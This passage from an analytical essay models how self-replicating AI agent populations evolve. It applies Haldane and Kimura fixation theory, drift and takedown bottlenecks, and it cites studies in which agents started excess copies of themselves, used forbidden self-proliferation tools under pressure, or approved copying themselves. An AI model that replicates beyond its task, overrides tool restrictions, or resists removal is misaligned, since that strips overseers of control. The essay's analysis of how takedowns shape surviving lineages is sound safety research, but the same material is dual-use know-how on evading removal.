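In the earlier run that ended in extinction, Hintze's rule chose parents without regard to whether their copies worked. The sterile variant that took 99 of the 100 parent draws spent almost nothing on training. Its q was zero, so its fitness was too, however often the rule selected it. Under the fixed budget, one such model could have added about 40 broken offspring to the pool but would have left no grandchildren.

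In a separate experiment, Hintze found that models kept replicating when selection rewarded both speed and working copies. The experiment followed a single lineage and scored each model by the square of its success rate divided by the compute it used per copy. Compute per copy fell more than 20,000-fold, from 60 to 0.0026 TFLOP.

### Measured differences in replication propensity

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of models' propensity to replicate. The study ran 21 models as agents on a computing cluster, in two scenarios with ten trials each. The instructions did not mention copying, but an agent could start more copies of itself to do its job. This tests for milder behavior than unprompted escape attempts, which the UK's AI Security Institute has not observed.

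In one scenario, the agent had to keep an online service responsive under heavy load. Starting more copies than the job required counted as "overuse". Qwen2.5-72B did this in every trial and started 66 copies in total, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did and started 20. Both copied themselves in all ten trials, so they differed in how much they copied, not in whether they could. If all else were equal, starting 3.3 times as many copies would give Qwen an s of 2.3.

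In the other scenario, an automated process kept shutting down the service's running copies. Claude Sonnet 4 overused in nine trials out of ten and Qwen2.5-72B in none, the reverse of their order in the first scenario. The tendency to replicate thus depends on the situation as well as the model, so a selection coefficient estimated from the first scenario could have the wrong sign in the second.

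Zhang and colleagues conclude that pressure to survive can weaken a model's restraint, but their evidence for OpenAI's o4-mini is weak because the differences are small and each setting had only ten trials. The model copied itself in two trials when the team told it not to use cluster resources, and in three when they added a threat of shutdown. Overuse rose from no trials to two.

Starting more copies did not reliably help an agent's service survive. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists results for all 21 models in the shutdown scenario. The automated process kept removing copies that an agent started within its original service, so the agent had to set up a separate service instead. Eighteen models started at least one copy, but only seven ever set up a separate service. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest copy count, 90, but succeeded in only 20% of its trials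 because it usually left the copies in its original service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, had a count of 62 and succeeded in 70%.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested whether agents would use a forbidden tool when the safe tool for the same task failed every time. The agents also received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. In scenarios about self-proliferation, OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool least often, in 8.8% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it most often, in 90.5%.

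Only 26 of the 199 self-proliferation scenarios concerned complete self-duplication, and the others covered behavior such as acquiring resources or evading detection, so this tenfold gap does not necessarily mean a tenfold difference in attempts to replicate. The gap also shrank when the team gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names. o3's rate rose to 38% and Gemini's to 93.9%, which reduced the ratio from about 10 to 2.5. The tools were simulated and no copy ever ran, so the test provides no information about q or L.

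Other tests measure q but not propensity. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, told 32 AI systems to copy themselves onto a device they could already access, and 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. That sevenfold difference could outweigh a large difference in propensity. But a larger model also needs more powerful hardware, so outside a laboratory it would probably find fewer machines it could run on.

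Comparisons between different companies' models also can't isolate the effect of propensity, because the models differ in many other ways. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, came closer to isolating a heritable change. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. In different versions, it meant the model's weights, its family of related models, its goal, its preferences or the single running process. The training text expressed no wishes or intentions. They then asked each version whether to approve a complete copy of itself that would not help with the task.

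The untrained models approved the proposal in 15% of responses. Approval rose to between 42% and 53% in versions trained to identify with something that can exist in several places (weights, family, goal or preferences), and to 24% in those trained to identify with the running process. The change is in the weights, so exact copies would inherit it. However, the models had no tools, and Hao and Ho stress that they measured approval of a proposal, not attempts to copy.

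If the variant's copying attempts rose in proportion to its approval of copying, which went from 15% to 53%, it would make about 3.5 times as many. It would still gain nothing if its removal rate also rose 3.5-fold, and the same training might raise that rate. The untrained models agreed to be shut down and replaced by an identical deployment in 47% of responses, while the versions that approved the most copying agreed in 74% to 95%. Nobody has yet tested such variants against each other to see whether the extra copies would outnumber the extra shutdowns.

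## How likely is a fitter variant to survive while it is rare?

Even a variant with a clear net advantage usually dies out if it starts as a single agent. In a population of steady size, if 1,000 lineages each start from one agent with a 5% edge, about 350 disappear in the first generation. The copies run the same risk as their parents, so about 500 lineages are gone after two generations and about 800 after ten, and only about 94 survive indefinitely.

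These figures come from a branching process, a model in which each agent leaves a random number of copies independently of the others. Independence is a reasonable assumption while the variant is rare, because its agents then compete almost entirely with residents. The assumption fails once the variant makes up a substantial share of the population, but by then the variant is unlikely to die out by chance.

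### Haldane's equation

Let p be the probability that a lineage starting from one agent never dies out. The lineage dies out only if every copy's own lineage does, which has probability (1 − p)ʲ if the first agent leaves j copies. Averaging over the possible values of j gives

1 − p = Σ Pr(j copies) × (1 − p)ʲ.

The simplest choice for the number of copies is a Poisson distribution, which arises when an agent has many independent chances to copy and each is unlikely to succeed. If the mean is m, the probability of j copies is e⁻ᵐmʲ/j!, and the sum reduces to

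1 − p = exp(−mp).

Haldane derived this equation in 1927, and *The Probability of Fixation in Populations of Changing Size* (Otto and Whitlock, 1997) repeats his derivation. If m is 1 or less, the only solution is p = 0, so the lineage is certain to die out. If m is greater than 1, there is also a positive solution, which is the survival probability.

In a population of steady size, a resident leaves one working copy on average and a variant leaves m = 1 + s. (A parent that keeps running again counts as one of its own successors.) Taking logarithms and expanding in powers of p gives

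s = p/2 + p²/3 + p³/4 + …

When s is small, only the first term matters, so p ≈ 2s. For a 5% edge, this approximation gives 10%, close to the exact 9.4%. For a 50% edge, it gives 100%, but the exact figure is 58%.

The equation does not include population size, because a new variant's survival depends on what happens to its first few copies. A variant with a 5% edge has the same chance of surviving among ten thousand agents as among a billion.

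The risk of dying out by chance also passes fairly quickly. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* (Bürger, 2026) proves an upper limit on how long it lasts. With a 5% copying advantage and Poisson-distributed numbers of copies, a lineage still present after 47 generations has at least a 91% chance of surviving indefinitely.

### When a few agents make most of the copies

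For other distributions, the same averaging gives a more general rule. If p is small, (1 − p)ʲ is approximately 1 − jp + j(j − 1)p²/2. The average of j is m, and when m is close to 1 the average of j(j − 1) is close to σ², the variance in the number of copies. The equation becomes

1 − p ≈ 1 − mp + σ²p²/2, and so p ≈ 2s/σ².

A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, here about 1, so the formula reduces to Haldane's 2s. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) compares the formula to a signal-to-noise ratio, with s as the signal and σ² as the noise. In *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2019) proved the formula for weak selection in a broad class of large populations of fixed size. Their 2020 paper of the same title extended the proof to stronger selection.

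The next table compares five copying patterns, all with a mean of 1.05 copies per agent. The patterns are assumptions, and the survival figures are exact solutions of the averaging equation.

| Copying pattern | Variance (σ²) | Agents that leave no copies | Lineages that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of agents leave one copy, 5% leave two | 0.05 | 0% | 100% |
| Poisson | 1.05 | 35% | 9.4% |
| Constant rates of copying and removal | 2.15 | 49% | 4.8% |
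| Superspreading | 12.1 | 78% | 0.9% |
| 5% of agents leave 21 copies, 95% leave none | 20.9 | 95% | 0.5% |

The third row describes agents that copy at a steady rate until a takedown or crash removes them, as in the previous section's model. Some agents last much longer than others, so the number of copies per agent varies more than in the Poisson case. The survival probability is exactly 1 − 1/W, where W is the agent's fitness.

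The fourth row uses a pattern from epidemiology called superspreading, in which a few infected people cause most of the new infections. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005) stressed after the SARS outbreak that an average can hide such differences. Epidemiologists describe the unevenness with a parameter k, which makes the variance m + m²/k, so a smaller k means more uneven spread. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put k at about 0.1 for the early pandemic, which implies that roughly 10% of infected people caused 80% of transmission. The table uses k = 0.1.

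With superspreading, even a fast-spreading pathogen can easily die out while it is rare. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Nielsen, Eilersen and colleagues, 2022) considers a disease in which each case infects three others on average and the dispersion parameter k is 0.16, roughly the estimate for SARS. An outbreak that starts from one case has a 24% chance of surviving. If the number of infections per case followed a Poisson distribution, the chance would be 94%.

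Nielsen and colleagues also simulated competition between two virus variants that were equally infectious on average but differed in how unevenly they spread. When each person had at most about ten contacts, the variant that spread more evenly gained ground because the limit cut off the other variant's largest outbreaks. When they removed the limit, both variants spread equally well. So with unlimited contacts, uneven spread lowers a lineage's chance of getting started but does not slow its later growth.

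No published test appears to have measured σ² for AI agents. It could be large, because an agent on a well-connected machine with a GPU might make dozens of copies while one on an isolated machine makes none. These differences matter even if they are not heritable, since a new variant may start on a bad machine.

A variant's chance of survival also depends on how its advantage arises. *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* (Cui and Yuan, 2018) studies mutants that make the usual number of offspring in less time. If residents make two copies per generation and crowding removes half of them, such a mutant survives with probability s/ln 2, where s is the advantage in copy number that would give the same growth rate. At s = 5%, this is about 7%, compared with 10% under the 2s rule. The probability is lower because the faster copier gains an extra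 round of copying only after about 14 generations, and most new lineages have died out by then.

### Growing and shrinking populations

If the whole population changes in size by a factor R per generation, a resident leaves R working copies on average, and the variant leaves m = R(1 + s). The next table gives solutions to Haldane's equation for three kinds of agent, assuming Poisson copying and constant R.

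| Change per generation (R) | Variant with a 5% edge | Ordinary agent | Variant with a 5% handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 26% | 18% | 8% |
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 77% |
| 4 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In a steady population, a variant with a 5% edge has some chance of survival, while an ordinary lineage has none under the branching model, which assumes an unlimited population. In a finite population, an ordinary lineage can still take over by drift. If the population doubles every generation, the same edge adds only two percentage points to the chance of survival. Most variants survive when growth is that fast, whether good or bad, and nearly all survive at fourfold growth.

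Superspreading weakens this effect. With k = 0.1 and a population that doubles every generation, 12% of lineages with the 5% edge survive, compared with 11% of ordinary ones.

When a population grows slowly, at a rate r per generation, Otto and Whitlock approximate a new variant's probability of survival as p ≈ 2(s + r), where s is its selective advantage. Growth therefore helps the variant survive as much as an equally large selective advantage would. The approximation fails when growth is fast: if the population doubles each generation (r = 1) and s = 0.05, it gives a probability of 210%.

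Growth also ends when hosts run out, so the table overstates survival for variants that arise late in an expansion. Otto and Whitlock derive a formula for a population of N agents that levels off at a maximum of K:

p ≈ 2sK(s + r)/(sK + rN).

If s is 5% and r is 10%, a variant that arises when the population is at 1% of its maximum has a 29% chance of surviving. The chance falls to 15% at half the maximum and 10% at the maximum. According to *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations*, the formula requires a large population and values of s and r below about 0.1.

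A variant can survive an expansion without taking over. In a doubling population, a less fit variant grows in number while its share shrinks, and once growth stops, the residents begin to displace it. Otto and Whitlock simulated this with a single mutant among 100 individuals, running each case a million times.

| Population size | Takeovers with a 1% edge | Takeovers with a 1% handicap |
|---|---|---|
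| Stays at 100 | 2.3% | 0.30% |
| Doubles after 10 generations | 3.7% | 0.09% |
| Halves after 10 generations | 1.6% | 0.57% |

Population growth made takeover more likely for the fitter mutant and less likely for the less fit one. A rapid expansion of AI agents would therefore accumulate varied lineages, and selection would act on them mostly after the expansion slowed. By then each of the fitter lineages would have many agents, so chance would rarely eliminate them.

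In a population that shrinks by 10% per generation, a variant with a 5% edge leaves 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 copies on average and dies out unless the decline ends. Such a variant, if it arose at the start of the decline, has a 3.9% chance of surviving if the decline lasts ten generations and the population then holds steady, and a 1.9% chance if the decline lasts 20. A variant needs an edge of more than 11% to grow during the decline. One with a 20% edge would survive 14% of the time.

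A population decline favors variants that escape its cause. Otto and Whitlock give the example of insects exposed to a new pesticide. Fully resistant mutants multiply while the rest of the population collapses, but partly resistant ones usually decline too. A takedown campaign could have the same effect on AI agents if it removed nearly all residents but missed one variant.

*On the Fixation Process of a Beneficial Mutation in a Variable Environment* (Uecker and Hermisson, 2011) models how a resistant mutant can rescue a declining population. The environment can support fewer residents every day, but the mutant can restore the population to its original size. A mutant that appears later faces less competition and is more likely to survive, but fewer residents are left to produce it. Successful mutants therefore arise at the highest rate partway through the decline. In one worked example,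 the population had a 39% chance of rescue.

Their general result allows the selection coefficient and the population size to change in any way over time, as long as the variant has a sufficient advantage on average:

p = 1 / (1 + ∫ μ(t) e^(−ρ(t)) dt).

Here μ(t) is the rate of removal per variant agent at time t, and e^ρ(t) is the expected size of the lineage at that time. Early removals matter most because the factor e^(−ρ(t)) shrinks as the expected lineage grows. With constant rates, the formula reduces to the 1 − 1/W given above.

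Uecker and Hermisson show that small trends in s can greatly affect a variant's chance of survival. If its edge starts at 1% and rises by only 0.01 percentage points per generation, the variant is about 50% more likely to survive than if the edge had stayed at 1%. A short fitness test would not detect so slow a change, so a laboratory comparison of two agent variants could measure s well and still give a poor forecast of which new lineages last.

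### Variants that change the size of the population

So far we have assumed that the population grows or shrinks for reasons unrelated to the rare variant. But a variant might raise the limit on the whole population by publishing a list of usable hosts that every agent can read. It might also shrink the population by copying itself so conspicuously that defenders start removing agents of every kind.

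*Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (Joshi, Halder and colleagues, 2026) models a variant that has a constant selection coefficient, s, and whose share of the population also determines how many individuals the environment can support. The change in population size affects all individuals equally, so it doesn't alter s, but it does alter the strength of drift. As a variant that raises the supportable number spreads, the population grows and the variant is less likely to be lost by chance. If the variant becomes rarer, the population shrinks again.

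In the simplest version of the model, population size increases linearly with the variant's share. The next table applies this version to a variant with a 5% advantage.

| Starting population | If the variant takes over | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 200 | 10.3% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10.3% |

A hundredfold increase triples the variant's chance of survival in a population of 100 but barely changes it in one of 10,000. A single variant agent makes up only 0.01% of the larger population, so at first it adds about 1% to the total, whereas it nearly doubles the smaller population.

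A fitter variant's chance of survival depends most on how it affects the population's size while it is still rare. Joshi and colleagues found that population growth gives a variant almost no help if it starts only after the variant has become common. If the variant sharply shrinks the population as soon as it appears, its chance of survival can fall well below 2s. This could happen to a variant whose first few copies provoked a general takedown.

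In the model, the first agent has about a 37% chance of leaving no copies if the variant's replication advantage, s, is small. This caps the variant's survival probability at about 63%, even with a large boost, because the boost usually comes too late to help the first agent. Only a boost big enough to multiply the population within a single generation can raise this cap.

It is an open question how often variants affect population size in these ways. Joshi and colleagues offer no measurements, even from living populations, and say that experiments are needed to determine which of their models apply.

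### How many origins are enough?

A variant that fails once may arise again. If n lineages start independently and each survives with probability p, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%,

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p),

which is roughly 3/p when p is small. A variant with a 5% edge and Poisson copying needs 31 independent origins in a steady population, 11 in one that grows by 10% per generation, and 2 in one that doubles. In a steady population with constant rates of copying and removal it needs 62, and with superspreading about 340.

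The waiting times calculated earlier assumed that 10% of useful variants survive. If only 0.9% survived, as in the superspreading example, the average wait for a lasting variant among 10,000 agents would rise from 1,000 generations to more than 11,000.

The same formula gives a threshold for establishment, because 31 variant agents alive at once have the same combined chance of survival as 31 separate origins. *Probability of Extinction and Peak Time for Multi-Type Epidemics* uses a similar threshold for new COVID-19 variants, defining establishment as the number of cases beyond which chance extinction is unlikely. *Multi-scale modelling reveals that early super-spreader events are a likely contributor* (Goyal, Reeves and Schiffer, 2022) found that, in simulations with realistic superspreading, most highly infectious variants died out when they started from one case, but few did when they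 started from 100.

Virus records from Québec show a similar pattern outside simulations. *A small number of early introductions seeded widespread transmission of SARS-CoV-2* estimates that the virus entered the province 579 to 682 times during the first wave. Only 7 to 12 introductions led to more than 50 sequenced cases each, or probably about 1,000 infections. More than half left just one sequenced case. Luck was only part of the reason some lineages spread widely, since the successful ones also tended to arrive early. The Québec lineages were not fitter variants competing with a resident, so their success rate of about 1% is not an estimate of p for such a variant.

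Uecker and Hermisson also calculate how much surviving lineages benefit from early luck. On average, such a lineage later grows as if it had begun with 1/p agents, or about 11 for a 5% edge. This head start shortens the sweeps calculated earlier by about 37 generations on average.

Someone who deliberately releases a new agent variant can avoid most of the early risk of extinction by starting many copies at once. Under Poisson copying, a variant with a 5% edge that starts with 31 copies has a 95% chance of surviving, but only if the copies survive or fail independently. If all 31 run on one cloud account, a single takedown can remove them together, and the variant's chance may be little better than if it had started with one copy.

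## When does chance outweigh selection?

Even if all agents are equally fit, one agent's descendants will eventually fill a population of fixed size by luck alone. If N identical agents are running now, each has a 1/N chance of being that ancestor. Haldane's equation assumes an unlimited population and so leaves out this effect, which matters a great deal among 20 agents but hardly at all among a million.

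### Kimura's formula

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived a formula that covers selection and drift together. For one new variant in a Wright-Fisher population of N agents, the probability of fixation is

u = (1 − exp(−2s)) / (1 − exp(−2Ns)).

The numerator is close to 2s when s is small, and is roughly the variant's chance of escaping early loss. The denominator corrects for population size. When Ns is large, it is almost exactly 1 and barely changes u. When Ns is small, it is well below 1, which raises u because a variant in a small population can reach fixation by chance.

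To derive the formula, let u(x) be the chance of takeover from a share of x. The share will have changed a generation later, but the average of u over all the possible new shares must still equal u(x). Selection moves the share by sx(1 − x) per generation on average, and drift scatters it with a variance of x(1 − x)/N. If both changes are small, the requirement becomes

sx(1 − x)u′(x) + [x(1 − x)/2N]u″(x) = 0,

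or u″ = −2Ns u′. The slope of u therefore shrinks in proportion to exp(−2Nsx). Since u must be 0 at a share of 0 and 1 at a share of 1,

u(x) = (1 − exp(−2Nsx)) / (1 − exp(−2Ns)),

and setting x = 1/N gives the formula for a single agent. (Kimura's own version has 4Ns in the exponent because he was counting organisms with two copies of each gene.)

| Agents (N) | 5% edge | No edge | 1% handicap | 5% handicap |
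|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11% | 5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.32% | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A variant with a 5% edge has about the same chance of takeover in all three populations, but a variant with no edge has a smaller chance in larger populations. The 5% edge therefore makes takeover 95 times as likely among 1,000 agents, but only about twice as likely among 20.

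The formula agrees well with the simulations that Otto and Whitlock ran for a constant population of 100. It becomes less accurate when s is large. For a 50% edge in a large population, it gives a 63% chance of fixation, while the exact answer is 58%. *From Bad to Good* points out that the formula also assumes the variant's lineage doesn't change again before it fixes or dies out. Agents that edit their own code could easily break that assumption.

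### The drift threshold

When Ns is small, the formula for a single agent is approximately

u ≈ 1/N + s.

The first term is the chance of taking over by luck, and the second is what selection adds. They are equal when s = 1/N, so drift dominates when s is well below 1/N. Drift takes on the order of N generations to carry a variant to loss or fixation. In that time, selection multiplies the variant's odds by about exp(Ns), which is only 1.1 when Ns is 0.1.

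In real populations the threshold is 1/Ne, where Ne is the effective population size, the size of an idealized population that would drift as much as the real one. In Hintze's experiment, so few models could reproduce when the second mutation appeared that Ne was probably near 10 and the threshold near 10%. The mutation's 75% advantage was far above that, but a 5% advantage would probably have made little difference to whether it spread.

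Below the threshold, harmful variants can take over too. In the table, a variant with a 5% handicap has a 1.6% chance of taking over a population of 20 agents, about a third of the chance of a variant with no handicap. By Kimura's formula, a variant with an edge of s is exp(2s(N − 1)) times as likely to fix as one with an equal handicap. For s = 5% and 20 agents, this ratio is 6.7. So if harmful changes of this size are more than 6.7 times as common as useful ones, the population will fix more harmful changes than useful ones, and its fitness will tend to fall. Among 100 agents the ratio is about 20,000, so harmful changes would have to be more than 20,000 times as common to have the same effect.

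Biologists call variants near or below the threshold nearly neutral. In 1973 the geneticist Tomoko Ohta proposed that many molecular changes in living things are nearly neutral, slightly harmful but not harmful enough for selection to remove them from small populations. A slightly wasteful startup script might persist among agents for the same reason.

Chance can eliminate a favored variant even in a large population, where drift has little effect. Kimura also considers a variant whose edge varies at random from one generation to the next, for all its carriers at once. If the average edge is less than half the variance of the edge, the variant can die out however many agents carry it. For example, if the edge averages 0.1% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a variant that has already reached 1% of a very large population has only about a 3% chance of taking over, by Kimura's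 calculation.

### Why the effective size is below the head count

With Ne and N kept apart, the formula for one new variant becomes

u = (1 − exp(−2sNe/N)) / (1 − exp(−2sNe)).

A single new variant with a small advantage s in a large population has a probability of about 2sNe/N of taking over, where N is the population size and Ne is the effective population size. Joshi and colleagues note that biologists often set Ne equal to N for convenience, although Ne is nearly always smaller in living populations.

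One reason is that some agents leave many more copies than others. If the number of working copies per agent has a mean of one and a variance of σ², then Ne is about N/σ². With the superspreading pattern described earlier (k = 0.1), the variance is 11, so 10,000 agents drift as if there were only about 900. The same effect reduced a rare variant's chance of survival from 2s to 2s/σ².

Drift is also stronger when groups of related agents succeed or fail together. Suppose 1,000 agents run on 50 cloud accounts, 20 on each, and whole accounts succeed or fail as a unit. If all the agents on an account descend from one founder and carry the same variant, the population drifts roughly as much as one of 50 independent agents, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to 2%. If variants were instead thoroughly mixed across accounts, closing one account would remove a random sample of 20 agents, and sharing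 accounts would add almost no drift.

Virus data suggest that shared fate can matter more than superspreading. *Lineage frequency time series reveal elevated levels of genetic drift* (Yu, Ascensao and colleagues, 2024) tracked the shares of SARS-CoV-2 lineages in England using more than 490,000 sequenced samples. Drift builds up from week to week but sampling error does not, so the team could separate the two. The effective population size was 20 to 590 times smaller than the number of infected people calculated from a national survey. Published measurements of superspreading were too low to explain the gap, and selection could account for a factor of two at most.

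Yu and colleagues propose that tight social groups explain much of the rest. Once the virus enters a household or a circle of friends, it may infect nearly everyone, so one chance transmission can lead to many infections. In their simulations, larger groups led to more infections but the same amount of drift, because drift depended mainly on how many groups the virus had reached. The explanation is plausible but unproven, since the data could not separate the effect of social structure from that of superspreading that contact tracers had missed. A later study of English regions, *Uncovering heterogeneous intercommunity disease transmission from neutral allele frequency time series*, found a narrower gap, with effective population sizes 18 to 29 times smaller than the number of people infected.

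Past bottlenecks also reduce the effective population size, Ne. Drift adds variance proportional to 1/N in each generation, where N is the population size, so Ne over time is the harmonic mean of N, which depends mostly on the smallest values. If a population spends nine generations at 10,000 agents and one at 10, its Ne is about 99.

Foll, Poh and colleagues (2014), in *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance*, compared this prediction with measurements. They grew influenza virus in cell cultures, starting each new culture from a small sample of the last one. The smallest samples held a few dozen viruses, and the team assumed that each culture then grew to a million over 13 generations. The harmonic mean of the population sizes was therefore about 700. The effective sizes they estimated from the virus's genes were lower, at 176 and 226 in two experiments. Unequal copying probably explains part of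 the difference, because some infected cells release far more viruses than others. Selection could still work at these sizes. A known drug-resistance mutation, with an estimated s of 0.15, or about 30 times the drift threshold, rose quickly to fixation when the drug was present.

### A takedown cycle

Suppose 20 agents double in number every generation, reaching 10,240 after nine generations. A takedown then removes all but 20 at random, unlike the targeted takedowns considered earlier, and the cycle begins again. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to make the bottleneck severe.

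The population averages about 2,000 agents over the ten sizes from 20 to 10,240, but the harmonic mean of those sizes gives an Ne of about 100. This calculation treats each of the nine doublings and the cut as one round of Wright-Fisher sampling. The cut contributes half of the drift. Most of the rest comes from the first few doublings, when one agent's failure to copy noticeably changes the variants' shares. If every agent kept running and made exactly one copy per generation, growth would add no drift and Ne would be about 200.

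Now let one of the first 20 agents carry a variant with a 5% edge. Its share starts at 5%, and nine generations of selection multiply its odds by 1.05⁹, or 1.55. The expected share just before the takedown is therefore about 7.5%, or some 770 agents. If the share is exactly 7.5%, the chance that none of the 20 survivors carries the variant is

(1 − 0.075)²⁰ ≈ 0.21.

A variant with no edge would still be at 5% and would disappear with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Even with its edge, the fitter variant is removed by a single random cut about 20% of the time, although hundreds of agents carry it.

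The 21% figure is too optimistic for a variant that starts as a single agent, because it leaves out luck during growth. With Poisson copying, the variant has a roughly 40% chance of being gone by the end of the first cycle.

A variant that gets through has better prospects, because it will often begin the next cycle with two or more of the 20 places. As Foll and colleagues note, the mathematician Warren Ewens showed that in a population whose size cycles regularly, the chance of fixation is about the same as in a constant population with the harmonic mean size. Selection acts in nine of the ten steps here, so the average edge is 4.5% per step. With Ne = 100 and a starting share of 5%, Kimura's formula gives the variant about a 36% chance of eventual takeover. For an edge of 0.5%, below the 1% threshold, the chance is about 7%, only slightly higher than the 5% for a variant with no edge.

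Few new variants would start in such a good position. Half the copies in a cycle appear in the last doubling, and a variant that arises then has a 1 in 512 chance of surviving the takedown. Its chance of takeover is about 0.07%. If a useful change is equally likely to arise in any copy, the average chance of takeover over the whole cycle is about 0.3%, compared with 9.4% in a population of constant size.

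A useful change could therefore appear repeatedly without lasting. Suppose one copy in a thousand carries a new version of the 5% variant. The variant would arise about 20 times per cycle, but more than four in five takedowns would remove every new lineage. It would take about 15 cycles on average to produce a lineage that lasts.

### When bottlenecks slow adaptation

Biologists routinely run such cycles in laboratory evolution experiments, letting a culture of microbes grow, moving a small sample into fresh medium, and repeating. In *The Probability That Beneficial Mutations Are Lost in Populations with Periodic Bottlenecks*, Wahl and Gerrish (2001) calculated how often regular dilution eliminates useful mutations and used the result to define an effective population size. They obtained the same approximation whether they modeled growth in separate generations or continuously.

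Bottlenecks make each useful mutation less likely to survive, but they don't always slow adaptation. Wahl points out in lecture slides that a population of constant size also loses many of its members, since if every cell divides, half the cells must disappear each generation. In a population that grows freely between bottlenecks, a new mutation can multiply for several generations before any cells are removed. In Wahl's analysis, adaptation per cycle was fastest when about 13.5% of the population survived each bottleneck.

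Delaney, Letten and Engelstädter (2023), in *Frequent, infinitesimal bottlenecks maximize the rate of microbial adaptation*, reached a different answer by measuring adaptation per hour instead of per cycle. They also corrected the way earlier models drew the survivors, which could leave more mutants after a cut than before it. Both changes were necessary for the new result. For a fixed peak population and exponential growth, the rate at which lasting useful mutations arise is proportional to

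ln(1/D) / (1/D − 1),

where D is the fraction that survives each cut. The next table applies the formula.

| Fraction surviving each cut | Rate of adaptation, relative to continuous mild removal |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 69% |
| 1/10 | 26% |
| 1/100 | 4.7% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.7% |

Milder cuts happen more often, since the population needs less time to recover. In the limit, removal is continuous and adaptation is fastest. Frequent small takedowns would thus hinder adaptation much less than rare, deep ones that let the population return to the same peak. The same theory can help people prevent evolution. Bittihn, Hasty and Tsimring (2016), in *Suppression of beneficial mutations in dynamic microbial populations*, calculated how strongly periodic dilution suppresses useful mutations, partly to help engineers keep synthetic gene circuits stable.

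The answer changes if cuts come at fixed times and the population always recovers early. Izutsu, Lake and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution*, kept 48 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* for 150 days, diluting them 2-, 8-, 100- or 1,000-fold each day. All of them regrew to about 500 million cells before the next dilution. Deeper cuts left more room for growth, so the bacteria went through about ten generations a day after a 1,000-fold dilution but only three after an 8-fold one. The populations with 100- and 1,000-fold dilutions adapted sooner and became fitter than those with 8-fold dilutions. (The 2-fold group was not comparable, because selection there seemed to favor traits other than fast growth.)

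Simulations by Izutsu and colleagues suggest why. When useful mutations were very rare, 8-fold dilution gave the fastest adaptation, because losing even one noticeably slowed the population's progress. At the much higher rate estimated for *E. coli*, about 1.7 per million cells, 100-fold dilution was best. At that rate, many useful mutations competed at once, so losing most of them did little harm, and the extra generations helped the best ones spread.

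Even the deepest of these cuts left more than 100,000 cells, which puts the drift threshold below 0.001%. The experiment is therefore of little use for predicting what happens after a takedown that leaves 20 agents. Delaney and colleagues cite another *E. coli* experiment that included a deeper cut. Over 380 generations, populations diluted 10-fold adapted faster than populations diluted a millionfold. In the most extreme experiments, biologists restart each population from a single cell, which leaves almost no variation for selection to act on. Random mutations accumulate, and fitness declines because more of them are harmful than useful.

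How harsher takedowns affect adaptation in AI agents depends on how many agents survive, how common useful changes are, and whether the population fills its hosts again before the next takedown.

Bottlenecks can also determine which changes succeed. *Bottlenecks can constrain and channel evolutionary paths* (Gamblin, Gandon and colleagues, 2023) models a population with common mutations that help slightly and rare ones that help a lot. A mutation is likely to appear only if the peak population exceeds one divided by the mutation rate. It is likely to survive the bottleneck only if the number of carriers just beforehand exceeds the dilution factor, which is 512 in the takedown example.

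Mild cuts and short cycles therefore favor common, slightly helpful mutations, while deep cuts followed by long growth favor rare, very helpful ones, which multiply fast enough to survive the cuts. Gamblin and colleagues derived these rules for very large populations. In simulations of finite populations, the boundaries were blurred but still visible. They warn that a biologist who sees mutations appear in the same order every time might conclude that the second works only in combination with the first, even though the population sizes alone explain the order. An analyst comparing successive versions of an agent could make the same mistake.

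### Losing a variant and losing the population

In the takedown example, exactly 20 agents always survive, so a takedown can eliminate a variant but never the whole population. A real takedown would leave a variable number. If each agent survives independently, the chance that no member of a group survives is about exp(−n), where n is the group's expected number of survivors. The variant with 770 agents has 1.5 expected survivors, so it disappears in 22% of takedowns. The whole population, with 20 expected survivors, disappears in about two takedowns per billion.

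Eliminating the population requires a much deeper cut. With three expected survivors, there is a 5% chance that no agents survive. The chance that the population eventually dies out is about 9% if each survivor then leaves a random number of copies, averaging two, because a few survivors may all fail to leave a lasting lineage. Agents that depend on each other's help might need more survivors to recover at all. Both percentages assume that agents survive independently, so they don't apply to agents that all rely on one account or model.

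*Population Bottlenecks Strongly Affect the Evolutionary Dynamics of Antibiotic Persistence* describes an experiment that exposed *E. coli* to a high dose of an antibiotic every day and then diluted the survivors between 10-fold and 500-fold, with 40 populations at each dilution. In the first cycle, the mildest dilution passed on about 3,000 living cells and the harshest about 60. Most of the strongly diluted populations went extinct. Random sampling would almost never eliminate a population with 60 expected survivors, so the antibiotic probably left far fewer cells alive in some cycles than in others.

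## How does network structure change selection?

The calculations so far mostly assume that an agent can copy itself to any machine. In practice, firewalls, passwords and account permissions would limit each agent to certain machines. These limits can nearly double a variant's chance of taking over or reduce it to almost zero, depending on the network's layout and how places for new copies open up.

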